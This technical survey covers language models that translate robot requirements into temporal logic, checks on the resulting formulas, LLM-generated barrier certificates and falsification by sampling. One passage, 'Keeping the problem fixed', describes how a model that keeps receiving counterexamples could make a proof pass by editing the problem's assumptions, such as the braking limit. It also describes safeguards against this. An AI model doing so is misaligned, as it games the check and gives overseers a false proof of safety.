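| Check | near ∧ slow | strong until | misspelt name | steps for seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| List of allowed names | misses | misses | catches | misses |
| Satisfiable and not trivial | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| Vacuity | misses | misses | catches | misses |
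| Realizability | catches | catches | misses | misses |

None of these checks can detect that time steps were confused with seconds, because the formula is the same in both cases and only its interpretation differs. Detecting this error requires a separate check of the units.

**Grammar.** A language model writes a formula one token (a word or fragment) at a time, and at each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, present GraFT, which runs a parser alongside the model. The parser tracks the formula so far and lists the tokens that may legally come next, of which there are between 1 and 20. GraFT sets all other scores to minus infinity, so a legal token v with score z_v gets the probability

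exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z_u) over the legal tokens u)

and an illegal token gets probability 0. The output is therefore always grammatical. During training GraFT applies the same mask, using the correct formula to determine which tokens are legal. With training examples from all three of its test datasets, it translated 99.1 to 99.9% of sentences correctly. When one dataset was missing from the training data, accuracy on that dataset was between 21.2 and 63.2%, with the grammar as good as ever.

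*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of grammar from that of other aids. The tool is meant for small models that a company can run on its own computers. It restricts the model's output to the grammar, adds similar solved examples to the prompt, returns the parser's error messages to the model, and uses a solver to check for contradictions among the finished formulas. On 70 test sentences, Mistral-Nemo alone produced valid syntax 51.4% of the time and the right meaning 31.4% of the time. Putting the grammar in the prompt and enforcing it during generation raised valid syntax to 85.7%, but the share of formulas with the right meaning fell to 27.1%. Adding solved examples raised that share to 67.1%.

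However, those examples need to resemble the task. The best version of LTLGuard, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, got 75% of 36 hard sentences right, but 15 of the 36 shared a template with an example in the collection. Without the overlapping examples, it got 50% right, or 63.9% if other plausible readings are accepted.

**Satisfiability.** A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true, and trivial if every trace does. Either failing is a sure sign of a bad translation, and standard software can detect both. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, make these tests part of training as well as a filter on the output. Their 3-billion-parameter model writes a stylized English version of the formula, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", which a fixed program converts to LTL. During reinforcement learning it receives the reward

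R = α·[it parses] + β·[it is satisfiable and not trivial] − γ·(cost of repairs)

No term in the reward R depends on whether the formula matches the sentence. Training with R still raised accuracy from 18.2% to 27.8%. The share of outputs that passed all the tests also rose, from about 73% to 86%, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from fewer broken formulas.

That leaves a large gap between passing and being right. The filter caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas and let 71.6% through. Depending on which of Quansah and Bonnah's tables one starts from, between 52 and 58% of everything the system produced was well formed, satisfiable, non-trivial and wrong. (The low accuracy reflects a small model, deeply nested formulas and a strict standard, equivalence to a single reference. It should not be set against Newcomb and Ochoa's 83%.)

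Of 100 wrong formulas that had passed, 28 used the wrong operator among until, weak until and release. Another 41 applied an operator to the wrong part of the sentence, for example (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). These two formulas differ on a two-step trace where only p is true at the first step and only q at the second. The formula as written is false at the first step, because p U q holds and r does not. The intended formula is true there, because q is false and so q → r holds.

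Checking satisfiability is more useful on a whole set of rules than on a single formula. Andresel and colleagues tried "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", and the solver correctly reported a contradiction. When they reworded the second rule as "no request shall be granted", the language model translated it as G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The solver again reported a contradiction, but this one was between the second and third rules and came from the translation. With two other wordings, the model joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removes the contradiction.

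Without the third rule, the other two would not contradict each other, because both hold if nobody ever makes a request. Similarly, G (near → slow) and G (near → ¬slow) are consistent because both hold if nobody is ever near. A vacuity check guards against this by testing whether each rule's condition can come true in the model of the robot and its surroundings. For a single rule, the check exposes the misspelled humna_near. For a set of rules, it amounts to adding "someone will be near" before looking for contradictions.

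**Realizability.** A formula is realizable if the robot has a strategy that makes it true whatever the people and objects around it do. G (near ∧ slow) is satisfiable, since someone could follow the robot around forever, but it isn't realizable, because the robot can't make anyone do so. Likewise, the robot can't satisfy the strong until if the person never leaves. The result depends on who controls each proposition. In the earlier shelf rule, "clear" means that the robot has moved away from the shelf, so the strong until is realizable and the check doesn't flag it. Newcomb and Ochoa mention that the requirements tool FRET includes realizability analysis for rules written in its structured English. Checking realizability generally takes much more computation than checking satisfiability, which is one reason to run the faster checks first.

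### Comparing independent formulas

If several language models translate the same sentence, their disagreements show which parts of the translation to check. The formulas have to be compared by meaning, not just by text. GPT 5.2 had the best accuracy in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, but two of its attempts at the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Two formulas φ and ψ mean the same if neither φ ∧ ¬ψ nor ¬φ ∧ ψ has a solution. Any solution is a trace on which they differ. To find one, software converts each formula into an automaton, a finite network of states that processes a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it.

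*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system built around this comparison, using a version of LTL for finite traces. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two formulas, and a program sends back any formula that uses a proposition not on the allowed list. For each formula, the system then collects traces that only that formula accepts, and traces that the formula rejects but another accepts. Kimi K2.5 judges whether each trace fits the original sentence, and the models use those judgements to revise their formulas. The reasoning is that judging one concrete sequence of events is easier than writing a complete specification.

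NeuroSTAR's gain over ordinary prompting with examples is modest. On two datasets without ambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100%, and ordinary prompting scored 93.4% and 97.4%. With the ambiguous sentences left in, NeuroSTAR scored 87.8% and 75.8%, and ordinary prompting scored 86.2% and 76.5%. Ambiguity affected the scores far more than the choice of method did. A typical ambiguous sentence is "first go to A, then proceed to B and stay there". The reference formulas allow the robot to pass through B on its way to A, but Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" should rule this out.

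NeuroSTAR stops when all the formulas are equivalent. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the models can all make the same mistake, though in their tests this was much rarer than all of them being right. I expect shared mistakes to be most common where the wrong reading is the usual one in English, because the models have learned from much the same text.

### Putting the question to a person

Someone who can't read LTL can still judge whether a trace should be allowed. For example, a reviewer can say whether the robot may creep along all afternoon if a person stands by the shelf the whole time. The formula should use W (weak until) if the answer is yes and U (until) if it is no.

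Saha and colleagues used this kind of judgement on Virginia's driving laws, for which no reference formulas existed. They translated 108 sections, averaging 273 words. One translation never converged and another produced a trivially true formula. For each of the other 106, they computed a shortest trace that violated the formula, and members of the team judged whether it would also break the law. They decided that it would in 89 cases. As they point out, this is a weak test, because a formula can be right about one trace and wrong about others.

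A person's approval of a trace shows even less when the propositions are vague. The section on aggressive driving lists speeding, following too closely and several other offences, but the resulting formula was G ¬ego_aggressive_driving. A reader who sees the trace "ego_aggressive_driving is true" will agree that it breaks the law, but nobody has said what the car must detect. Similarly, a person who approves a trace that uses the robot's "near" may be picturing 2 m when the program uses 0.5 m. Showing distances, speeds and a clock instead of proposition names would help, and would also reveal the confusion between steps and seconds.

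A person can also correct the model's translations of individual phrases, as users do in the interactive system nl2spec. On the same 36 hard sentences, these corrections raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1% with OpenAI's Codex, an old model, according to results cited by Andresel and colleagues.

Back-translation, which turns the formula back into English, is less work for the reader. A fixed program, or a model that hasn't seen the original sentence, is safer for this, since a model that has seen it may just repeat the intended meaning. Even a faithful back-translation can hide an error, because ordinary English uses "until" for both U and W. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula and found the explanations helpful in their own review, but they did not test whether non-experts could use them to spot mistakes. Quansah and Bonnah state that human evaluation confirmed the quality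 of their system's explanations, but they give no figures in their results.

Asking a model to review its own formulas is no substitute for an outside check. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 0.473 on a measure of how closely its STL formulas matched the references, and its score fell to 0.442 after it revised them unaided. In their system, KGST, a fine-tuned Llama model writes a draft. GPT-4 then revises the draft using the five most similar of the 14,000 sentence-formula pairs in the training data. KGST scored 0.559. Human judges accepted 62.4% of its formulas on this dataset and 54.6% on an older one, so a large share were wrong even with outside help.

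One sentence can defeat nearly all of these checks at once. Andresel and colleagues discuss "whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which may refer to moments when at least one of a and b is false or only to moments when both are. The robot's version might be "go slowly whenever the aisle and the shelf front are not clear", with the translation

G ((¬aisle_clear ∧ ¬front_clear) → slow)

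The formula allows the robot to drive at full speed when someone is standing in the aisle and the shelf front is clear. Yet it is grammatical, satisfiable and realizable, its names are on the list, and its condition can come true. Several models might well agree on it, and its back-translation would read exactly like the original. A trace would reveal the problem, but only if at least one model had produced the other reading or somebody thought to ask about this case.

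### From an accepted formula to a constraint

One way to make an accepted formula affect what the robot does is to apply it to the plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which sits between a language model that plans and the robot. A second, trusted language model receives general safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings, and writes LTL formulas about the objects and actions available there. A control synthesis module then works out a sequence of actions that satisfies the formulas. This protects against a planner that breaks the rules, but if the trusted model has mistranslated a rule, the synthesis module will enforce the mistranslation.

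A sequence of actions doesn't specify how fast the robot moves or how hard it brakes. For STL formulas, a safety filter can use a time-varying barrier, an approach Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas introduced in 2019. The barrier is a function b of the state and the time t, constructed so that the formula holds if b never becomes negative. The filter's condition is the same as for an ordinary CBF, except that b also changes with time, even if the robot stands still.

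Suppose a robot is 11 m from its goal, and the instruction is to be within 1 m of it within 10 seconds. In STL that is F[0,10] (distance ≤ 1), and a suitable barrier is

b = 11 − t − distance

At the start b is 0. At t = 10 it equals 1 − distance, so the robot has arrived if b is still at least 0. Keeping b at or above 0 also limits the distance at the times in between. For example, the robot must be within 6 m after five seconds. If s is the speed towards the goal, b changes at the rate s − 1. When b is 0, the filter must therefore keep s at 1 m/s or more so that b does not fall.

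A robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s can't do that. It falls behind schedule immediately, and after ten seconds it is still 3 m from the goal, with b at −2. The formula translates the instruction correctly and passes the grammar and satisfiability checks. A realizability check would expose the problem only if the model included the robot's top speed. A different barrier doesn't help. For instance, the robot is fast enough to keep 9 − 0.8t − distance from falling, but its value at the start is already −2. The robot needs a later deadline or a closer starting point.

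Even when the deadline is feasible, b is stricter than the formula. A fast robot could wait five seconds and then cover the 10 m at 2 m/s, which satisfies the formula but makes b negative on the way. This strictness limits the robot's choices but does not reduce safety. A more serious limitation is that b, like h1, depends on position but not speed, so it works only on a robot that can change its speed instantly.

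Barriers that are each valid alone can conflict when a robot has several tasks at once. If the goal is next to the glass shelf, b requires the robot to move forward while h3 requires it to hold back, and there may be no command that satisfies both. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) handles sets of tasks for several robots whose motions affect one another. The commands in its method can jump, but the standard proof for barrier filters assumes that they don't. The paper therefore uses nonsmooth analysis, the mathematics of functions with kinks and jumps, to prove that the robots still complete their tasks.

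## Getting candidate barrier functions from a language model

An engineer can read the barrier for a simple deadline from the formula, and h3 came from calculating a stopping distance, but most systems are harder. Engineers traditionally choose a template, such as "a polynomial of degree 4", and let a solver search for the coefficients. This works only if some function of that shape is a valid certificate. A language model can propose the shape and the coefficients together. It can be a general-purpose model prompted in a loop or a small model trained on solved examples.

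### Prompting in a loop

BarrierBench, which Taheri and colleagues posted in November 2025, consists of 100 test systems and a program that tries to solve them. The systems have between one and eight state variables. In 68 of them there are also inputs, so the language model has to supply a controller as well as a barrier. The program works like this:

1. It searches a database of solved systems for ones with the same number of variables, the same kind of equations and sets of the same shape. A language model picks the most similar one.
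2. The language model receives the equations, the initial and unsafe sets, the three barrier conditions and the solved example, with a warning not to copy it. It returns a barrier B with plain numbers as coefficients, and a controller if the system has inputs.
3. The program tries the candidate at 5,000 sample points. If it finds no violation, it passes the candidate to an SMT solver, which looks for a counterexample among all states.
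4. If the candidate fails, the model gets two attempts at changing the coefficients while keeping the form of the function.
5. It then gets two attempts at changing the terms themselves, but has to keep the polynomial's degree.
6. If that fails too, the model starts again with a new form, and the prompt lists what it has already tried.

With five iterations of up to four refinements each, the model can propose at most 25 candidates. The program adds every solved system to the database.

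The shelf example shows why the order of these steps makes sense. Suppose the model proposes d − 0.5 − v²/6, which has the right form but assumes that the robot can brake at 3 m/s². Under the real maximum of 2 m/s², its rate of change is −v + (2v/6)·2 = −v/3, so it falls whenever the robot moves. Changing one coefficient is enough to repair it, because with any number between about 2.6 and 4 in place of the 6, the function never falls and has the right sign on both sets.

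The function h1 = d − 0.5 needs a v² term. Changing its coefficients can't repair it, because it has no term for speed, and adding a linear term, as in d − 0.5 − c·v, isn't enough. Under full braking, the function with the linear term changes at the rate −v + 2c, so at 3 m/s it avoids falling only if c is at least 1.5. But c can be at most 1.17 if the function is to be non-negative at d = 4 and v = 3, which is in the initial set. A v² term raises the degree, so the BarrierBench program could add it only by starting again at step 6.

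Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the whole loop. ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues solved 8 of the remaining 10 systems with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger checker. The 90 successes with Claude Sonnet 4 came at these stages:

| Iteration | First proposal | After changing coefficients | After changing terms | Total |
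|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 9 | 5 | 63 |
| Second | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Third to fifth | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 63 | 14 | 13 | 90 |

Taheri and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the retrieved examples. But the first proposal, which used an example whenever the database had a suitable one, solved only 8 more systems than the single prompt did. The other 41 extra successes came from later attempts. It is hard to tell how many of those were due to feedback, because the single prompt allowed one attempt and the loop allowed up to 25. A fairer comparison would give the model 25 independent attempts without feedback, but the paper doesn't report one.

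The systems also resemble one another, which may make retrieval look more useful than it would be on a new robot. When Cao and colleagues built their own benchmark, they kept only 32 of the 100 systems as independent problems. They dropped 13 as close variants of others and 54 as simpler than they looked, for instance because a controller could cancel the nonlinear terms.

The 10 unsolved systems mostly combine trigonometric and exponential functions. For some, the language model found no valid barrier, and for others the SMT solvers timed out. Going by the labels in Cao and colleagues' list, one of the 10 is a wheeled robot that must stay inside a box. The robot would be safe if it never moved, but then B wouldn't fall anywhere, and BarrierBench requires B to be strictly falling wherever it equals 0. The strict condition therefore rules out the simplest safe controller, much as it ruled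 out h3 because of one parked position.

### Checking a published certificate by hand

One of the certificates that Taheri and colleagues print is short enough to check on paper. The system has four variables and no inputs:

- x1 changes at the rate −x1 + 4.5
- x2 changes at the rate x1 − x2 − 3
- x3 changes at the rate −0.5·x3
- x4 changes at the rate −0.3·x4

The unsafe set is the box where x1 and x2 are both between 9 and 10 and x3 and x4 are both between −5 and 5. In the initial set, x1 is between 1.75 and 2.25, and x2 and x3 are between −0.1 and 0.1. The paper gives no interval for x4, so assume that it is also between −0.1 and 0.1. The language model proposed

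B = (x1 − 4.5)² + (x2 − 1.5)² + x3² + x4² − 25

where B ≤ 0 means safe. The system is at rest at x1 = 4.5, x2 = 1.5 and x3 = x4 = 0, so B is the squared distance from the rest point minus 25. The claim is that no trajectory leaves the ball of radius 5 around that point.

On the initial set, B is largest at the corner farthest from the rest point. The squared distance there is 2.75² + 1.6² + 0.1² + 0.1², or about 10.14, so B is about −14.86 and the first condition holds. It would still hold for any x4 between −3.8 and 3.8, so the missing interval hardly matters. On the unsafe set, B is smallest where x1 = x2 = 9 and x3 = x4 = 0. There it equals 4.5² + 7.5² − 25 = 51.5, which is positive as required.

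For the third condition, write p for x1 − 4.5 and q for x2 − 1.5. Then p changes at the rate −p and q at the rate p − q, and the chain rule gives

rate of change of B = −2p² + 2pq − 2q² − x3² − 0.6·x4²

The term 2pq can be positive, but the first three terms add up to −p² − q² − (p − q)². The whole expression is therefore minus a sum of squares and is 0 only at the rest point. Where B = 0, the state is 5 units away from the rest point, so B is strictly falling there and the certificate is valid.

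The problem is also easy. The language model only had to find the rest point and pick a radius, and any squared radius from 10.15 to 76 would have worked. The variables x3 and x4 shrink to 0 without affecting the other two, so the system is effectively two-dimensional. The system is not among the 32 that Cao and colleagues kept.

### Proposing the barrier and the controller together

Whether a barrier is valid can depend on how the robot is driven. h3 is valid under full braking, but when the robot brakes gently at 1 m/s², h3 changes at the rate −v/3 and is no longer valid. If one person designs a gentle controller and another designs h3, each may have done good work, but the two together do not prove that the robot is safe.

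For this reason BarrierBench asks for both at once. The program substitutes the proposed controller into the equations of motion, which leaves a system without inputs. This also makes checking easier, because the solver only has to check an inequality at every state, instead of showing that every state has some suitable input. However, the proof covers only a robot that uses this controller. A robot driven by another planner needs a safety filter, and B then has to meet the CBF condition as well.

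One of the systems with inputs looks like this:

- x1 changes at the rate x2 + u0
- x2 changes at the rate −0.95·sin(x1) − 0.02·x2 + 0.01·x3 + u1
- x3 changes at the rate −0.1·x3 + 0.02·x1 + u2
- x4 changes at the rate −0.03·x4 + 0.01·x2 + u3

The system starts within 0.3 of the origin and must stay within 2.5. The proposed barrier is the squared distance from the origin minus 4, and the controller is

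u0 = −3·x1 − 1.5·x2, u1 = −3·x2 + 0.8·sin(x1), u2 = −3·x3 − 0.05·x1, u3 = −3·x4 − 0.02·x2

This pair is valid too. Each input pulls its own variable towards 0, and u1 also cancels most of the sine. The remaining links between variables are too weak to offset this pull. Since |sin(x1)| never exceeds |x1|, B falls at a rate of at least 5.3 times the squared distance from the origin.

However, the system has a separate input for every variable, including x1, whose rate of change would otherwise be x2. On the shelf robot, this would be like an actuator that shifts the robot away from the glass without changing its speed. With such an actuator, even h1 could be a valid barrier.

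The inputs are also unlimited. The prompt asks for a controller that realistic actuators can carry out, but none of the three conditions tests this. At x1 = 2, on the edge of the certified region, u0 is −6. Cao and colleagues include a version of this system in which no input may exceed 5 in magnitude, and the published controller would fail in that version. A run that starts in the initial set never needs an input larger than about 1, so a better-designed controller could meet the limit. For a similar two-dimensional system with inputs limited to 1, their language model proposed inputs of the form −x/(1 + x²), which never exceed 0.5 in magnitude.

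### What to tell the model after a failure

Taheri and colleagues write that their program returns counterexamples to the language model, but the prompts in their paper contain only the names of the failed conditions and the number of counterexamples. If the model proposed h1, the program would report that the third condition failed at, say, 700 points. A single state would be more useful. For example, h1 is falling at 3 m/s when d = 0.5 and v = 3, which points directly to the missing speed term.

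Cao and colleagues' program does return the states themselves, up to five per failed screening. It prompts the model to change the form of the expression when new coefficients can't deal with the evidence. Neither study measured how much the coordinates of a counterexample help, though the experiment would be easy to run.

A change that fixes a candidate at one state can violate a condition at another. If the model has proposed d − 0.5 − v and is told that this function falls at 3 m/s, it may replace v with 1.5v. This fixes the problem at that speed but makes the function negative on part of the initial set. After the next counterexample, the model might propose the original function again. Both programs therefore include earlier failed candidates in the prompt.

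The model should also be able to tell a wrong candidate from one the checker couldn't handle. Cao and colleagues label a timeout as a diagnostic, not a counterexample. A candidate can also fail because of its formatting. In one of their runs, the model wrote "B = 1 − x1² − x2²" where the program expected only the right-hand side. The program returned the parser's error, and the model sent the same function without "B =". The function later turned out to be a valid barrier, but the model might have abandoned it if the program had reported only that the candidate had failed.

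### Training a model on problems built backwards

A general-purpose model may need many calls to find a barrier for one system. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, instead trained a small model to write a barrier in one pass. No large collection of systems with known certificates existed for training, so they drew certificates at random and built a system to fit each one.

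Their program draws a random polynomial B and sets the equations of motion to

f = −∇B + S∇B

Here f is the vector of rates of change, and ∇B is the gradient of B, which points in the direction B rises fastest. S is a random skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that its entry in row i, column j is minus the entry in row j, column i. The first term moves the state in a direction that decreases B, and the second moves it along a contour where B stays the same.

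To see why B is then a barrier, take its Lie derivative, which is the dot product of ∇B and f:

∇B · f = −|∇B|² + ∇B · (S∇B)

For any vector w, w · (Sw) is the sum of S_ij·w_i·w_j over all i and j. The (i, j) and (j, i) terms cancel, and the diagonal entries of S are 0, so the sum is 0. That leaves −|∇B|², which is never positive, so B never rises and a trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 stays there. The strict version of the condition also holds if ∇B is nonzero everywhere on the boundary B = 0, which is true of almost every random polynomial.

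For example, let B = x² + y² − 1 and let the two off-diagonal entries of S be −s and s. Then x changes at the rate −2x − 2sy and y at the rate −2y + 2sx. The state spirals towards the origin, and B changes at the rate −4x² − 4y².

The program still has to choose the initial and unsafe sets. It finds the lowest point of B in the domain and puts the initial box around it, then puts the unsafe box around a high point on the domain's edge. This works if the boxes are small enough for B to keep the right sign throughout each. To get more variety, the program also stretches, mirrors and shifts the axes. These changes preserve the certificate, but they amount to changing the units and origin and add no new kinds of motion.

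Ren and Zhao generated 100,000 pairs in this way, with two to five variables, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They then tested it on 1,000 further systems and checked each proposed barrier with sums of squares. For comparison they ran two existing tools on the same systems. PENBMI is a numerical solver that searches for the barrier's coefficients and the rest of the proof at the same time. FOSSIL 2.0 trains a neural network as the barrier for each system and uses an SMT solver to find counterexamples. It had ten different settings to try on each system. The share of systems solved was as follows:

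| Variables | Fine-tuned model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |
| All | 61.0% | 36.4% | 58.7% |

FOSSIL is clearly better with two or three variables, and the fine-tuned model with four or five. The overall lead of 2.3 points depends on how many systems of each size are in the test. The fine-tuned model averaged 1.8 seconds per system, compared with 14.3 for FOSSIL and 24.5 for PENBMI. This speed could be useful to a robot whose unsafe set changes as it moves. But the method covers only systems without inputs, so the controller has to come from elsewhere.

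The main weakness of this comparison is that the test systems came from the same generator as the training data. Ren and Zhao used a different random seed, which prevents exact copies, but every test system still has the form −∇B + S∇B. When S is 0, you can recover B by integrating the equations of motion and reversing the sign. A model trained on 100,000 examples can learn to recover B from systems of this form, at least in part, while PENBMI and FOSSIL were not trained on any of them.

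The recipe can't produce a training pair that resembles the shelf problem, or one for any other vehicle that can stop in both safe and unsafe places. Wherever a system built this way is at rest, f is 0, so the Lie derivative −|∇B|² is also 0 and B has no slope. The braking robot can be parked at any distance from the shelf, so if its barrier fitted the recipe, B would have no slope at any parked position and therefore the same value at all of them. B couldn't distinguish a robot parked 0.2 m from the glass from one parked 10 m away.

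One result suggests that the model learned more than the recipe. Ren and Zhao also gave it a three-variable system from the literature, and it proposed a quadratic barrier that passed the check. The barrier has a nonzero slope at the origin, where the system is at rest, and this combination never occurs in the training data. But this is a single example that they chose themselves. Running the model on the BarrierBench systems that have no inputs would be a much better test.

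### Keeping the problem fixed

In the backward construction, the program chooses the equations of motion to suit the certificate. This is a sensible way to make exercises, but doing the same for a real robot would make an invalid certificate appear valid.

The barrier d − 0.5 − v²/6 fails because the robot can brake at only 2 m/s², but it becomes valid if someone changes that limit to 3 m/s² in the problem file. Similarly, d − 0.5 − v fails at 3 m/s but becomes valid if the problem says that the robot never exceeds 2 m/s. After either one-number edit, the checker would correctly report a proof, but the proof wouldn't apply to the actual robot. A language model that keeps getting counterexamples could therefore get a proof by editing the problem, if it is able to. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, by adding a reasonable-sounding assumption such as "at normal operating speeds".

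The best protection is to give the model no way to make such edits. In Cao and colleagues' program, the model returns a certificate, a controller if one is needed, and notes on how it constructed them. The program generates every proof obligation from the original problem, whatever assumptions the notes contain. The prompt also forbids the model from removing a counterexample by restricting its claim to a smaller region. BarrierBench's answer format likewise accepts only a barrier and a controller. But because BarrierBench sets no limits on the control inputs, a model can still make a problem easier by using a controller that demands more than any real motor could deliver. For systems that have input limits, Cao and colleagues prevent this by making the limits a separate proof obligation.

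The checking program can change the problem too. Some SMT solvers can't handle sines, so Taheri and colleagues' program replaces them with Taylor approximations, which are polynomials that match a function closely near one point. The usual cubic approximation of sin(x) gives 0.67 at x = 2, where the true value is 0.91. An error of this size makes no difference in the four-input example above, because B falls so fast. If B fell more slowly, the error could matter, and a proof for the approximate equations would not carry over to the original equations unless someone also bounded the error.

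## Searching for counterexamples by sampling and falsification

A solver may need minutes or hours to prove that a candidate is valid, and sometimes it never finishes, but evaluating the candidate at a single state takes almost no time. Programs therefore usually try thousands of states, or simulate hundreds of drives, before they attempt a proof. A single violation shows that the candidate is wrong. A search that finds no violations is harder to interpret, because the strength of that evidence depends on how the program searched.

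### What a clean sample is worth

The BarrierBench program screens each candidate barrier at 5,000 points. Taheri and colleagues take 30% of these from the initial set, 30% from the unsafe set and 40% from the whole state space. That leaves 2,000 points for checking the third condition, which concerns how the barrier changes as the system moves.

Suppose a condition fails in a region that fills a fraction p of the space. Each random point misses that region with probability 1 − p, so n independent points all miss it with probability

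(1 − p)ⁿ

If the region fills 1% of the space, 2,000 points are practically certain to hit it. At 0.1% they miss it with probability 0.135, and at 0.01% with probability 0.82. The same formula also works in reverse. After 2,000 points without a violation, one can say with 95% confidence that the violating region fills less than 0.15% of the space. (A handy approximation for this limit is 3/n.)

A robot doesn't visit states at random. If every fast drive down the aisle passes through the same small region, the robot may enter that region daily.

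Sampling also becomes less reliable as the number of state variables grows. A box that spans 30% of each axis fills 9% of a two-dimensional space but only 0.007% of an eight-dimensional one, where 2,000 sampled points would all miss it 88% of the time. BarrierBench has systems of up to eight variables. Sampling alone could therefore let an invalid candidate through, so its program uses an SMT solver to check every candidate that passes.

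### Finding the boundary

All of this assumes that the program can test the condition at every point it draws. It can for BarrierBench's discrete-time systems, but in continuous time the third condition applies only where B = 0. In two dimensions that is a curve, which has no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it. Taheri and colleagues do not say how their program finds points there. A simple workaround is to test points where B is within a small tolerance of 0.

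The shelf robot shows how little that may achieve. Take the candidate

h = d − 0.5 − 1.15v

The candidate barrier function h has the right sign on the initial and unsafe sets, but it is invalid. Under full braking, h changes at the rate 2.3 − v, so it decreases on the part of its boundary where v is above 2.3. Suppose a test draws 2,000 random points with d between 0 and 10 and v between 0 and 3, and keeps those where h is within 0.01 of 0. This band fills 0.2% of the space, so only about four points land in it. The barrier condition fails on roughly a quarter of the band, and the probability that all 2,000 points miss that part is 0.39.

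A much better method for this candidate is to pick v at random and calculate d = 0.5 + 1.15v, so that every point lies on the boundary. A hundred such points are almost certain to expose the error.

Most candidates can't be rearranged so easily. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use a method that needs only the values and slopes of h:

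1. Pick a random state in the safe set and a second state a short random distance away.
2. If the line between them crosses the boundary, keep the crossing point. One can find it by repeatedly halving the line and keeping the half on which h changes sign.
3. Move the point along the boundary in the direction in which the violation grows fastest.
4. Pull the point back onto the boundary by adjusting it until |h| is close to 0, then repeat from step 3.

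The last two steps turn a random sample into a search, which can find much worse failures than sampling alone, even when sampling gives a fair estimate of how common failures are. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network as a control barrier function for a simulated quadcopter that balances a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and limited thrust. For each boundary state, they calculated how far even the best allowed input falls short of keeping the system safe. When they sampled the boundary evenly, 99% of the states passed. The average shortfall among the violations was 1.75, but a longer search found a state where it was 15.19.

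A new candidate has a new boundary, so new points have to be sampled. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) describes a related difficulty in training. A control barrier function (CBF) condition applies only inside the safe set, but nobody knows which sampled states are inside until the function exists. Earlier methods required the condition to hold at every sample in a region fixed in advance, which rules out some valid functions.

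Sampling also can't find a violation at an isolated state, such as the single parked position where h3 fails the strict condition. That violation is harmless, but sampling would also miss a harmful one at an isolated state.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

Testing an STL formula requires whole trajectories instead of single states. The robustness of each trajectory tells the search how close it is to a violation. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard definition, which builds the number up from the parts of the formula:

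| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the highest score of any moment between t + a and t + b |

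For "φ until ψ", the score of a moment is the smaller of the robustness of ψ at that moment and the lowest robustness of φ up to then. Suppose a robot must stay at or below 0.5 m/s until a person is at least 3 m away. If the person is 3.4 m away after six seconds and the robot's top speed so far has been 0.4 m/s, the two values are 0.4 for distance and 0.1 for speed, so that moment scores 0.1.

The robustness of an implication is the larger of the negated robustness of its condition and the robustness of its consequence. For the rule "if d < 1, then v ≤ 0.5", these are d − 1 and 0.5 − v. At d = 0.9 and v = 0.7, they are −0.1 and −0.2, so the rule's robustness is −0.1.

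That comparison mixes metres with metres per second. If someone records d in millimetres, the first number becomes −100 and the robustness becomes −0.2. The verdict is the same, but the robustness now depends on the speed instead of the distance, which changes how it guides the search. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe ForeSee, a tool that avoids such comparisons by calculating margins for some parts of the formula and only true or false for the rest.

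Falsification is then a minimization problem. The program looks for the start state x₀ and input signal u that give

the lowest value of ρ(φ, trajectory from x₀ under u)

where ρ is the robustness and φ the formula. It can stop as soon as it finds a negative value. Since an input signal has a value at every instant, the program usually represents it by a few numbers, such as the throttle position at seven times, and fills in the rest by interpolation.

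### Braking from a closer start

Full braking keeps the shelf robot safe from its original initial set. Suppose someone now switches it on closer to the glass, with d between 2.5 and 3.5 and v between 0 and 3. The robot brakes fully from the start, so there is no input signal to search over. It needs v²/4 metres to stop, and the robustness of G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5) is

ρ = d − v²/4 − 0.5

At v = 3, the safety margin is +0.15 for d = 2.9 but −0.25 for d = 2.5, so the start set contains a violation. Violations occur only at speeds above 2.83 m/s and starting distances close to 2.5 m. Integrating over that region gives an area of 0.021 out of a total of 3, or about 0.7% of the start set.

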